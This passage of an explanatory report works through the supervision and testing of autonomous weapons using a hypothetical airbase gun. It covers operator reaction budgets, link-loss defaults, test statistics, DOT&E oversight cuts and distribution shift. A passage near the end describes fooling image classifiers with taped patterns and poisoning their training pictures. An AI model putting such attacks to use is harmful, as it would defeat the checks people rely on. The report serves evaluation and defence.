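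Trials in which the operator never responds can distort the average further. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports driving-simulator studies in which some drivers might not take over at all. In one study, the software recorded each such case as "-2" instead of a reaction time. If analysts leave these cases out rather than counting them separately, a system whose operators often miss the prompt can still have an excellent average.

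Adding up separate averages for each step causes a similar problem, because the slow steps tend to occur together. In fog, the operator takes longer both to find the track and to recognise the object. Evaluators should therefore time the whole intervention, from the first sign to the final effect, as well as each step.

A testable requirement for the airbase gun might read: "With ten tracks on the screen, two hours into a watch, and an object approaching at up to 50 metres a second, the correct intervention takes effect within 30 seconds of the prompt in at least 95 of 100 trials. A missing response counts as a failure." The approving official can dispute the threshold of 95. A separate requirement should cover the veto, where the operator gets no prompt and has less time to act.

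### How many weapons one operator can supervise

The budget so far assumes that the operator has one gun to watch. Researchers on human-robot interaction call the number of machines that one person can control the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long someone can ignore it before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the performance back up. The usual formula is:

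**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

The formula adds one for the machine the operator is currently attending to. If each gun can run unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the formula gives 60 ÷ 20 + 1, or four guns per operator. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that the two ways to raise this number are to make the machines need attention less often and to shorten each interaction.

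Some of the early military work, including Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), concerned Tomahawk cruise missiles, which operators in experiments had to redirect in flight. A missile that flies itself needs little attention between commands, and published estimates of how many highly automated vehicles one operator can supervise go as high as 12 to 16.

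The basic formula overestimates the operator's capacity because it leaves out waiting. A machine may have to wait while the operator deals with another one, and again while the operator works out what has changed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added these delays to the model and tested it in a simulation of several drones. The predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. It still fell by 36% in a highly automated version in which the operator stepped in only when something needed correcting (management by exception). That version is the closest to an operator-supervised weapon. A cut of 36% would reduce the four guns to two or three.

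Even the corrected number is an average over time, and attacks tend to arrive together. Suppose two guns prompt the same operator at the same moment, each with a 30-second window. The operator spends 17 seconds on the first prompt. They already know about the second, but still need 13 seconds to understand it, decide and give the command. The link and the gun take another six seconds, so the second drone could not be destroyed until 36 seconds after the prompt, six seconds after it would have hit the base. One operator can therefore handle only one such prompt at a time, although the basic formula allows four guns.

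Neglect time also needs a stricter definition for weapons. When performance drops, a robot searching a building searches more slowly, but a gun could shoot at a helicopter. A gun's neglect time should therefore depend on how long a commander is willing to leave it unwatched, as well as on how long it usually runs without trouble.

### How much damage a fault can do before the operator stops it

Sometimes the first sign of a fault is a wrongful attack, and the operator can then only prevent the next one. Scharre bases his case for human control largely on this point. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before an operator can correct it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long the correction takes. A software fault is also likely to affect every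 weapon of the same type.

Suppose a software update makes the airbase gun classify the base's own inspection drones as hostile. Twenty of them are in the air, and the gun begins a new attack every five seconds. If the operator stops all firing 17 seconds after the first shot, the gun has already attacked at 0, 5, 10 and 15 seconds, so four drones are lost. If the operator at first believes a real raid is under way and takes a minute to stop the firing, the gun has attacked 12. If nobody can stop the gun, it attacks all 20 unless it runs out of ammunition. Five guns with the same update, each with plenty of drones in range, would make 20 wrongful attacks in the first 17 seconds.

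In a semi-autonomous version, the operator would have to approve each attack. Scharre compares this to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast, because in both cases one mistake does not automatically lead to the next. He also cites the Patriot crews who halted their system after it shot down friendly aircraft.

Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, and that a person may be unable to approve each shot when missiles arrive in large numbers. He still thinks that a rare failure across a whole fleet could be catastrophic, because thousands of copies of a program could make the same mistake at the same time, which thousands of people are unlikely to do.

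A specification can limit the damage without requiring approval for every shot. The airbase gun could stop after two attacks until the operator renews its permission. A fault would then destroy at most two drones per gun, even if the operator had fallen asleep. But in a genuine raid by ten drones, the operator would have to renew permission four times. A higher cap would mean fewer interruptions but more potential damage, so the approving official should know which cap the designers chose and why.

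### What happens when the operator is silent or the link fails

During a normal engagement, the airbase gun can fire if the operator says nothing, but once it has prompted the operator, it should hold fire if nobody answers. A gun that asked about a possible bird and then fired without an answer would arguably break the directive's rule about breaking off or getting more input. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 wording of that rule was narrower and mentioned only the time an engagement takes.

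When the operator doesn't respond, a safe default is easier to choose for a car than for a weapon. In one of the simulator studies by Gomaa and colleagues, a car that got no response from its driver braked to a halt before it reached the construction site ahead, and a stationary car is usually fairly safe. A gun that holds its fire won't hit the helicopter, but it also won't stop the drone that is about to hit the aircraft.

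Designers face the same choice when the link fails. Scharre sorts the options for uncrewed vehicles into three groups. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets a person has already authorised, and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets without approval. A mobile weapon can also return to base.

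| Default after losing the link | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Friendly aircraft and bystanders | An enemy with a jammer can disarm the weapon |
| Attack only targets a person already chose | The mission | Nobody can abort if civilians arrive |
| Attack new targets | The defence, while the software works | Nobody can stop a fault |
| Return to base | The weapon itself | The target may escape, and an armed weapon flies home unsupervised |

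The best response to a dropped link depends on the weapon. If the hunting munition returns to base or ditches in an empty area, it loses one target at most and avoids searching a hundred square kilometres unsupervised. Holding fire is much riskier for the airbase gun, because the base may be under attack when the link drops.

The airbase could avoid much of the problem by running a kilometre of cable from the shelter to the gun, because an enemy could not then cut the link with a jammer from miles away. The cable could still break, so the gun would still need a default action for when the link fails. Scharre notes that the supervised weapons in use when he wrote had wired connections and people close enough to disable them by hand, neither of which is possible for the hunting munition.

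The specification also has to define when a link counts as lost. Suppose the shelter sends the gun a signal every half second, and the gun stops firing after two seconds without one. If the gun can attack once every five seconds, it could make at most one attack in that time. A ten-second limit would allow two or even three. But a very short limit would disarm the base during every brief dropout.

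A link can fail in only one direction. If commands still reach the gun but the video has frozen, the operator may veto or approve an attack on the basis of an old picture. Evaluators should test that case separately and also check what happens when the connection returns. If the gun resumes firing at once, the operator has to supervise it before having time to understand what changed during the gap.

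### What the operator's screen has to show

Much of the time budget depends on the interface. The directive requires it to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also suggests that the interface could show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take itself. For the airbase gun, this could mean a countdown beside each hostile track with the words "will fire unless vetoed", and a different signal for "waiting for your decision".

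In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) writes that operators need to be able to observe the system's status, predict what it will do and influence it. She also reports proposals that the interface should show the current mode, warn when the system is near the limits of what it can handle and support the switch to manual control.

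On the airbase gun's screen, an evaluator could look for:

- the class the software has given each object, how certain it is, and the camera picture it used
- the time left before the gun fires
- the gun's mode and the edges of its assigned sector
- the age of the picture and the state of the link
- confirmation that the gun has received a veto

The last item matters because an operator who presses the button and sees no change may press it again, or may stop all fire and leave the base undefended.

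The controls should match the decision the operator is making. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers removed the need to control the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The airbase operator similarly needs a quick way to spare one helicopter. Taking over the turret and steering it away would add seconds and leave the gun unable to deal with other drones.

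Some of the engineers whom Puscas cites argue that simplifying a display may only hide the system's complexity from its users. If the gun's screen shows a red symbol without the blurred image behind it, the operator can read the screen faster but has no grounds for doubting the symbol. Showing everything would slow the operator down, so evaluators have to time people using the actual display and check whether their decisions are correct.

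Even a good display cannot keep an operator alert through hours when nothing happens. Puscas reports that people supervising a system cannot sustain constant attention, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to. Designers have proposed giving operators objects to search for or prompting them to check the system's status. Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness whom Puscas interviewed, thought operators need meaningful tasks. At the airbase, the operator could identify every new track during quiet periods, which would also give them practice in the step that takes longest.

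The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems to keep records of their target-selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association. If the records also included the time of each prompt, button press and shot, evaluators could compare interventions in service with the original time budget. They could then detect a slowdown before a drone got through, for instance if operators who took 23 seconds in trials were taking 28 on night shifts.

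## Testing the weapon in the conditions it was built for

Testers have to find out whether the airbase gun behaves as its requirements specify. They start with its stated operating conditions, which are the targets, places, weather, countermeasures and tasks in its specification. Even within those limits, they can test only a tiny share of the situations the gun might face. If 12 variables such as wind, light and target speed can each take ten values, there are a trillion combinations.

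The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is the main official American guide to this work. It lists 15 problems in testing autonomous systems and matches them with 29 methods. It recommends combining many kinds of test, because no single kind provides enough evidence, and does not claim that the 29 methods together guarantee success.

### From single parts to the whole weapon

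The Department of Defense advises testers to test individual parts first, such as the classifier and its camera, then groups of parts, and finally the whole weapon. New faults can appear at each step. For example, the airbase gun's classifier might recognise helicopters reliably, but the tracking software might swap the labels of a helicopter and a drone when their paths cross.

| Test | What testers do with the airbase gun | What they can learn | What they cannot learn |
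|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Give the classifier thousands of recorded images | How often it confuses helicopters with drones in those images | Whether the rest of the gun uses its answers correctly |
| Simulation | Run the gun's software in a virtual airbase | Where it fails across millions of combinations | Anything the virtual airbase gets wrong |
| Bench test | Run the software on the gun's own computer at normal speed | Whether its decisions arrive in time | How the real radar and camera perform |
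| Mixed live and simulated trial | Have the real gun respond to simulated drones | How it handles a raid too large or dangerous to stage | How its camera sees a real drone |
| Developmental trial | Fly real drones on a closed range, following a plan | Whether sensors, turret and ammunition work together | How ordinary crews cope when events don't follow a plan |
| Operational test | Let ordinary trained crews use the gun in an exercise | Whether a unit can defend a base with it | How often rare failures occur |

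The bench test is easy to overlook, but it matters because a computer that is quick with one track may slow down with ten, and the time budget for the gun's prompt had only seven seconds to spare.

The mixed trials are called "live, virtual and constructive". Live means real people with real equipment, virtual means real people at simulators, and constructive means the people are simulated too. Testers could feed a simulated raid of 20 drones into the real, unloaded gun while a real helicopter flies past at a safe distance. But the simulated drones bypass the camera's lens, so testers can't use them to learn how glare affects the camera.

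Simulations can cover a huge number of situations because they simplify each one. Operational tests are the most realistic, but they cost too much to repeat thousands of times. The Department of Defense therefore recommends alternating between the two. Testers first run a large batch of simulated engagements to find where the weapon always succeeds, always fails, or has an uncertain result. They then run most of their live trials on the uncertain cases. If the live results contradict the simulation, the testers correct the model and run the batch again before moving on to a larger part of the system.

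If the simulated gun always recognises a helicopter from the side and never recognises one flying straight at it out of a low sun, most of the live flights should approach from angles in between. A few should still present the side view, to check whether the simulation is right about it.

Operational testing comes late in a weapon's development, when a badly placed camera is expensive to move. The US government runs these tests itself, traditionally with weapons from a small early production run, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

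That is one reason officials want to merge the stages. The Pentagon's independent operational test office (DOT&E) wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Merging them would give evaluators more data and reveal faults earlier, but results from an old software version, or from a manufacturer's easy first trials, could more easily end up in the final count of successes.

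### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers disconnect the gun's trigger and fly a friendly helicopter through its sector 299 times, and the gun never classifies the helicopter as hostile. Its true error rate could still be above zero, so the testers need to estimate how high it could be.

If the gun made this mistake on 1% of flights, it would have a 0.99 probability of getting any one flight right. Its probability of getting 299 in a row right would be 0.99 to the power of 299, which is just under 0.05, so it would pass the test less than one time in 20. If a gun does pass, statisticians say the testers have 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

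For any number of trials *n*, the same reasoning means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*. The answer is close to a simple formula, often called the rule of three:

**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials, if none failed**

If the gun misclassifies the helicopter even once in 299 flights, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. To support a misclassification rate below 1% with one failure, the testers would have had to plan for 473 flights.

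| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials if none fail | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | About 63,000 |

"Below 1%" is a weak claim for a busy base. If friendly helicopters make 20 flights a day through the sector, an error rate of 1% means the gun classifies one of them as hostile every five days, and the operator has to notice and veto each attack. At 1 in 10,000, the gun would misclassify a flight about once in 500 days.

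Good weapons will also often fail this test. A gun with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 flights without a mistake only about 22% of the time. The manufacturer therefore has a strong incentive to argue that a flight on which the gun made a mistake was not a valid trial. An evaluator should ask for a list of every excluded trial, with the reasons. The testers also have to fix the number of flights in advance. If they add more after each failure until the figures look acceptable, a bad gun gets several chances to pass.

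### When the count misleads

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the software doesn't change between trials. Real test programmes can easily violate all three assumptions.

Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't help you predict the result of the next. Suppose the testers run 300 flights instead of 299, ten on each of 30 afternoons. If the light and the weather determine how the gun behaves, all ten flights on an afternoon will probably go the same way. In the worst case, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Repeating an identical simulation is even less useful, since the same software with the same inputs will normally produce the same result.

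The mix of conditions also matters. If the testers make 30 of the 300 flights at night, a record with no errors supports only the claim that the error rate at night is below 10%. That might not matter much at a base that rarely flies after dark. But if the base later moves half its flights to night, the overall error rate could be as high as about 5% without contradicting the night results.

Software changes are probably the most common way to invalidate the count of test flights. When the gun misclassifies a helicopter, engineers will want to correct the fault, but the corrected gun is strictly speaking a new one with no test flights. Most of the old evidence may still apply if the change is small and the engineers can show what it affects. Showing this is difficult with a classifier that has learned from examples, because retraining it on a few new pictures can change its answers to old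 ones. According to the guidebook, some systems are expected to receive updates every week or even every day, which is too often to make 299 live flights between updates.

### Spreading a few trials over many conditions

Testers can get more from a small number of flights by planning the conditions as a set. This is called the design of experiments, and Pentagon regulations require scientific methods of this sort. Suppose the testers care about light, weather and drone speed, and each has two settings. There are eight combinations, but they could begin with four:

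| Trial | Light | Weather | Drone speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Slow |
| 2 | Day | Fog | Fast |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Fast |
| 4 | Night | Fog | Slow |

Every pair of settings, such as night with fog or fog with a fast drone, appears in exactly one trial. The number of trials testers can skip grows quickly as they add conditions. Seven conditions with two settings each have 128 combinations, but eight trials can include every pair of settings.

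The plan above doesn't include a fast drone on a foggy night, so the testers will miss any fault that occurs only when speed, fog and darkness are combined. The Department of Defense recommends testing in rounds, so that the results of one set of trials determine the next. If the gun was slow to respond in both fog trials, the testers could study fog more closely in the second round.

Testers also learn more if they record a measurement on each flight instead of only a pass or a failure. If the gun must recognise a helicopter before it comes within 1,500 metres, recognising it at 1,510 metres is a pass, but the narrow margin is worrying.

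These methods work best when behaviour changes smoothly between the conditions that testers try. If testers know how far a round drops over 1,000 metres and over 1,400, they can use physics to work out the drop at 1,200. They may have no similar model to predict how a learned classifier will behave. It could recognise a helicopter at both distances and fail in between, so evaluators should be more cautious about estimating its performance between tested conditions.

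A designed test also raises the overall failure rate, because it deliberately includes difficult conditions more often than they occur at the base. Suppose the gun fails in 4% of foggy trials and 0.1% of clear ones. If half the trials take place in fog, the test's failure rate is about 2%. At a base with fog 5% of the time, the rate would be about 0.3%. An evaluator needs the separate rates for fog and clear weather to estimate the rate at the base.

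### Checking the simulation

A computer could simulate 30,000 helicopter flights overnight. If the gun's software made no mistakes, that would support an error rate below 1 in 10,000, but only for simulated helicopters. The testers would still have to show that the results hold for real flights.

Suppose the testers repeat 299 of the simulated flights with a real helicopter, and the gun does what the simulation predicted each time. By the rule of three, the real gun could still behave differently from the simulation on up to 1% of flights, so this agreement can't by itself support the claim of 1 in 10,000. The testers would need either far more live flights or a good physical reason to trust the simulation for flights they haven't repeated live, so simulation is more useful for choosing live trials than for replacing them.

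The Pentagon requires its organisations to verify and validate each simulation and then accredit it, which means formally accepting it for a specific use. Accreditation for studying flights in clear weather does not cover flights in fog. DOT&E accepts that not every combat scenario can be tested live, but it wants officials to keep checking simulations against physical tests.

A simulation can match a weapon's average performance and still be wrong about how much that performance varies. Suppose a real gun and its simulation both classify drones at an average distance of 2,500 metres, but the standard deviation is 400 metres for the real gun and 100 metres in the simulation. If both sets of distances follow a normal distribution, the real gun will classify about one drone in ten at less than 2,000 metres, while the simulated gun will almost never classify one that late. The guidebook therefore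 tells testers to compare the spread of the results as well as the average.

Some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so running a simulation faster can make its results less realistic. Testers get better evidence if they use the weapon's actual software, but the manufacturer may treat it as proprietary and refuse to share it. The buyer therefore has to negotiate access in the contract, perhaps years before the first test. The Department of Defense also prefers simulations that the government owns and runs independently, so that the company selling the weapon doesn't also supply the simulation used to test it.

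### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, even 30,000 clean trials would be far too few. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made the classic argument for this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They were concerned with software such as aircraft flight controls, which might be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They began with the calculation that gives the rule of three.

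At that rate, testers would expect to run one copy of the system for ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it failed once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would still expect to wait about 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could save time by removing faults one by one and projecting the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. It would take about 42 years even for a slower program that handles one input a minute, with tests running at 1,000 times normal speed.

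Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, the combined failure rate would be tiny. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could justify assuming independence, since testing it at such low failure rates would require the same impossible number of hours.

Later work has largely accepted the limit. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but states that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

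The usual response is to add other kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove mathematically that a small part of the software never breaks a certain rule, or add a simple monitor that blocks unsafe actions. Evaluators can also use Bayesian statistics to combine test results with what they believed beforehand.

Suppose they have studied the gun's design and think it equally likely that it misclassifies one helicopter in 100 or one in 10,000. After 299 flights without an error, the probability that the rate is one in 10,000 rises from 50% to about 95%. But that result depends on ruling out every rate in between. A gun that misclassifies one helicopter in 1,000 would pass the same test about 74% of the time, so 299 flights do little to distinguish it from a gun that misclassifies one in 10,000. Anyone who presents such a calculation should have to defend the starting probabilities.

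The airbase gun doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and ordinary operations could supply much of the evidence for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The base could leave the gun running with its trigger disconnected and record how it classifies every friendly helicopter that passes. At 20 flights a day, 30,000 flights would take just over four years. Five bases could do it in about ten months. The flights would have to be reasonably independent, and the manufacturer would have to keep the software unchanged throughout. The second condition is likely to be harder to meet if enemy drones keep changing.

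### Who checks the tests in the United States

Much of the guidebook's advice is missing from the rules that American weapon programmes must follow. GAO compared Pentagon test policy with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using detailed digital models of the product and asking users for feedback throughout. In December 2025 it reported that policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but that policies for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding, mostly did not. Major weapons and the middle tier account for most spending on weapons.

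GAO looked at policies because guidance is generally optional. The manager of a gun programme could therefore ignore the advice to involve testers early without breaking any rule. If the contract then did not secure access to the software, the testers might find out only when they tried to build the simulation.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

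The independent check on operational testing has also weakened. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, which Congress had created in 1983 after a series of weapon failures. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he called some of its functions redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

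GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a separate report on the cuts, found that they had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. By January 2026 the number of posts had recovered to 45. GAO also reported that the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Programmes left the list because they had finished testing, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

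Staff told GAO that DOT&E now lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that could cut the airbase gun's link. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the armed services might use such fast routes to avoid the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires. If the army bought the airbase gun through the middle tier, DOT&E would probably not oversee the programme.

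GAO found no case in which the cuts had led to a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. That is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller office is also less likely to detect such a fault.

Outsiders have also lost a source of information. By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. An official said the Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, but many of the reports had been public for years, and the watchdog group POGO has since posted copies.

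Congress may reverse part of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that is not yet law, has sections on the office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and a repository for test data. For now, an evaluator of an autonomous weapon's test report should ask who approved the test plan and who outside the programme has seen the raw data. If DOT&E does not oversee the weapon, the only independent check may come from the test organisation of the service that wants to buy it.

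## Testing how the weapon behaves in conditions nobody specified

Even a gun that has passed every trial in its stated operating conditions will meet new conditions in service. These may fall outside the specification or be untested combinations within it, and some are very hard to foresee. In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when most of their computer systems failed at the international date line, including navigation, fuel and some communications. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, attributes the failure to code that apparently could not handle the jump in time. The pilots got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault.

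Testers cannot plan a trial for a condition they have not thought of, but they can search for unexpected failures and limit the harm when the weapon gets something wrong.

### Why good results do not carry over

The airbase gun's 299 clean helicopter flights supported an error rate below 1% only because they resembled the flights it would encounter in service. Engineers call a loss of that resemblance distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several kinds. In the table, *x* is the camera's picture and *y* is the correct label for the object in it.

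| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the airbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(*x*), the pictures | p(*y* given *x*), the right label for each picture | Snow covers the hills behind the runway |
| Label shift | p(*y*), how common each kind of object is | p(*x* given *y*), what each kind looks like | Thousands of geese arrive in autumn |
| Concept shift | p(*y* given *x*), the right label for a picture | p(*x*), the pictures | The base starts flying a drone model that only the enemy used before |

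Concept shift is particularly awkward. The gun's pictures look just as they did in testing, but some of its old answers are now wrong.

Testers cannot rule out surprises by covering more conditions, because the number of combinations grows too fast. Suppose ten conditions matter, such as light, fog, wind and drone type, and each has four levels. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 combinations. At 20 live trials a day, testers would need more than 140 years to try each one once. A thousand computers, each simulating one engagement a minute, could do it in about 17 hours. But with 20 such conditions there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the same computers would need about 2,000 years.

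Even a set of 30 trials designed to include every pair of settings would miss more than half the combinations of three settings. Ten conditions produce 7,680 such combinations, and each trial covers only 120, so 30 trials cover at most 3,600.

An enemy can make failures more frequent by choosing the conditions. If the gun fails in one combination of conditions out of 10,000, and all of them are equally likely, it will fail about once in 10,000 engagements. But an enemy who discovers that combination can use it in every attack.

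In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group ARI describes two ways to cause errors in image-recognition software. Researchers have made such software read a stop sign as a speed limit by sticking tape on the sign in certain patterns. An enemy could also tamper with the pictures that engineers use to train the software, introducing errors before testing begins. Testers who take their own pictures from the same collection may not notice these errors.

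### Target recognition in unfamiliar scenes

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, engineers had trained the program to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle, then asked it to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. Air Force Times later reported that it was right about 25% of the time but rated its own confidence at 90%. Anyone relying on that rating would have had no warning of the failure. Because the angle and the number of missiles both changed, the result doesn't show which change caused the failure.

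Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, had a similar problem in 2022. According to ARI, its training pictures came mostly from Afghanistan, so it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until the programme added satellite images of Ukraine. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The Air Force Times article gives no bad-weather figure for the analysts, who probably also do worse in snow or fog. The software may have improved since then.

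Newer research suggests that the problem persists. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (November 2026) concerns synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes. The researchers trained a neural network to identify the type of vehicle in each picture. It was right 96.8% of the time in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% of the time in new ones. Random guessing would have scored 2.5%.

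The researchers then checked how much the network relied on the ground around the vehicle. When they gave it only the background, it named the missing vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time in familiar scenes, but only 6.9% of the time in new ones. When they removed the background and kept the vehicle, accuracy in new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been lowering accuracy there. But removing it recovered only eight of the 74 percentage points lost, so the network probably also had trouble recognizing the vehicles themselves.

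The same shortcut appeared in MSTAR, an older public collection of radar pictures of military vehicles. The researchers blanked out the middle of each picture, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still scored 73.3%, about seven times what guessing would achieve.

An evaluator could try this on the airbase gun by erasing the helicopter from a set of test pictures. If the classifier still labels the pictures "helicopter", it has probably learned to recognise the landing corridor, and it may miss a helicopter that approaches from somewhere else.

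Infrared software has shown a similar weakness. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that a detector performed significantly worse on satellite images in which ships appear tiny. Those images are very different from the usual test collections, so this is a harsher change than most weapons would face.

Training data can also be narrow for practical reasons. During experiments with a US Army command system, soldiers spent a week training software to recognise the old vehicles used as targets on a firing range, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*. That is a sensible first step, but success with wrecks on a familiar range would be weak evidence that the software could recognise intact tanks hidden in a wood.

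### Searching for failures

Boundary search looks for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour. Suppose the simulated gun recognises a helicopter when the sun is 40 degrees from the camera's line of sight, but not when it is 8 degrees away. The search program tries 24 degrees, then keeps halving the gap between the nearest success and the nearest failure. After five trials, it has located the boundary to within one degree.

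Testers can then see whether performance falls gradually or suddenly near the boundary. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) warns that common ways of reporting results hide this difference, for instance as smoke or leaves cover more of a vehicle. A sudden decline leaves commanders much less room for error than a gradual one.

Outlier search looks for results far from the rest, such as a run in which the gun took nine seconds to classify an object when it usually takes two. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a related method that uses AI models trained on both pictures and text to find kinds of picture that a classifier repeatedly gets wrong. The paper's military test data include footage from France and Norway that shows bad weather, camouflage and small objects.

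These searches can prove that a failure exists, but they can't rule out others. If the gun also fails when the sun is between 60 and 62 degrees away, a search between 8 and 40 degrees will miss that failure. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest leaving a safety margin around the expected conditions or warning the operator near the edge of those conditions. They concede that the edge may be hard to detect and that checking whether such limits are right is an open research problem.

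In adversarial testing, people or software play the enemy. A team attacking the airbase gun might repaint its drones, jam the radio link or fly a drone close behind a helicopter. Even if every attack fails, the gun may have weaknesses that the team lacked the time or knowledge to find. The Department of Defense also warns that testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. An evaluator should ask how long the team had and whether it could study the gun's software, as a capable enemy might after capturing a gun.

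Randomised simulation varies many conditions at once, including weather, terrain and faults in the weapon such as a noisy sensor, so it can produce combinations that no tester would have thought of. Suppose again that there are ten conditions with four levels each, and the gun fails only when four of them have particular settings. Each random run has a 1 in 256 chance of including that combination, so 1,000 runs will find the fault about 98% of the time. If the fault needs eight particular settings, the chance per run is 1 in 65,536, and 1,000 runs will find it only about 1.5% of the time.

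The results also apply only to the conditions and ranges that someone programmed. A simulation of the F-22 could have exposed the date-line fault only if it included a realistic clock and let the aircraft fly far enough to cross the line.

### Proofs and detectors for unfamiliar inputs

With formal verification, engineers write a rule mathematically and prove that a model of the system can never break it. Suppose the gun's firing logic depends on 12 on-off signals. A computer can check all 4,096 combinations and prove that the gun never fires while the stop command is active. The proof holds in snow, at the date line and in conditions nobody has imagined, as long as the real gun matches the model. A short circuit that fires the gun by itself would be outside the model.

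The method suits small, well-defined parts of a weapon, but the Department of Defense warns that it can become too expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Engineers have no precise definition of which pictures show a helicopter, so they can't state the rule "never fire at a helicopter" in a form they could prove for the classifier.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs typically compares each new picture with the training pictures and flags any that differ too much. The gun could then hold its fire and prompt the operator, but only separate tests can show whether the operator would do any better.

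Such detectors can easily raise too many false alarms. Suppose the gun's sensors pick up 1,000 objects a day, ten of them unfamiliar. If the detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar objects and 5% of the familiar ones, the operator will get about 59 prompts a day, about 50 of them unnecessary. With a stricter threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar objects.

Some detectors need examples of the change they are supposed to detect, according to *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which tries to avoid this by using large general-purpose vision models. Such models may be hard to fit on a small weapon. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that detectors may have to run on board, with little computing power and strict time limits.

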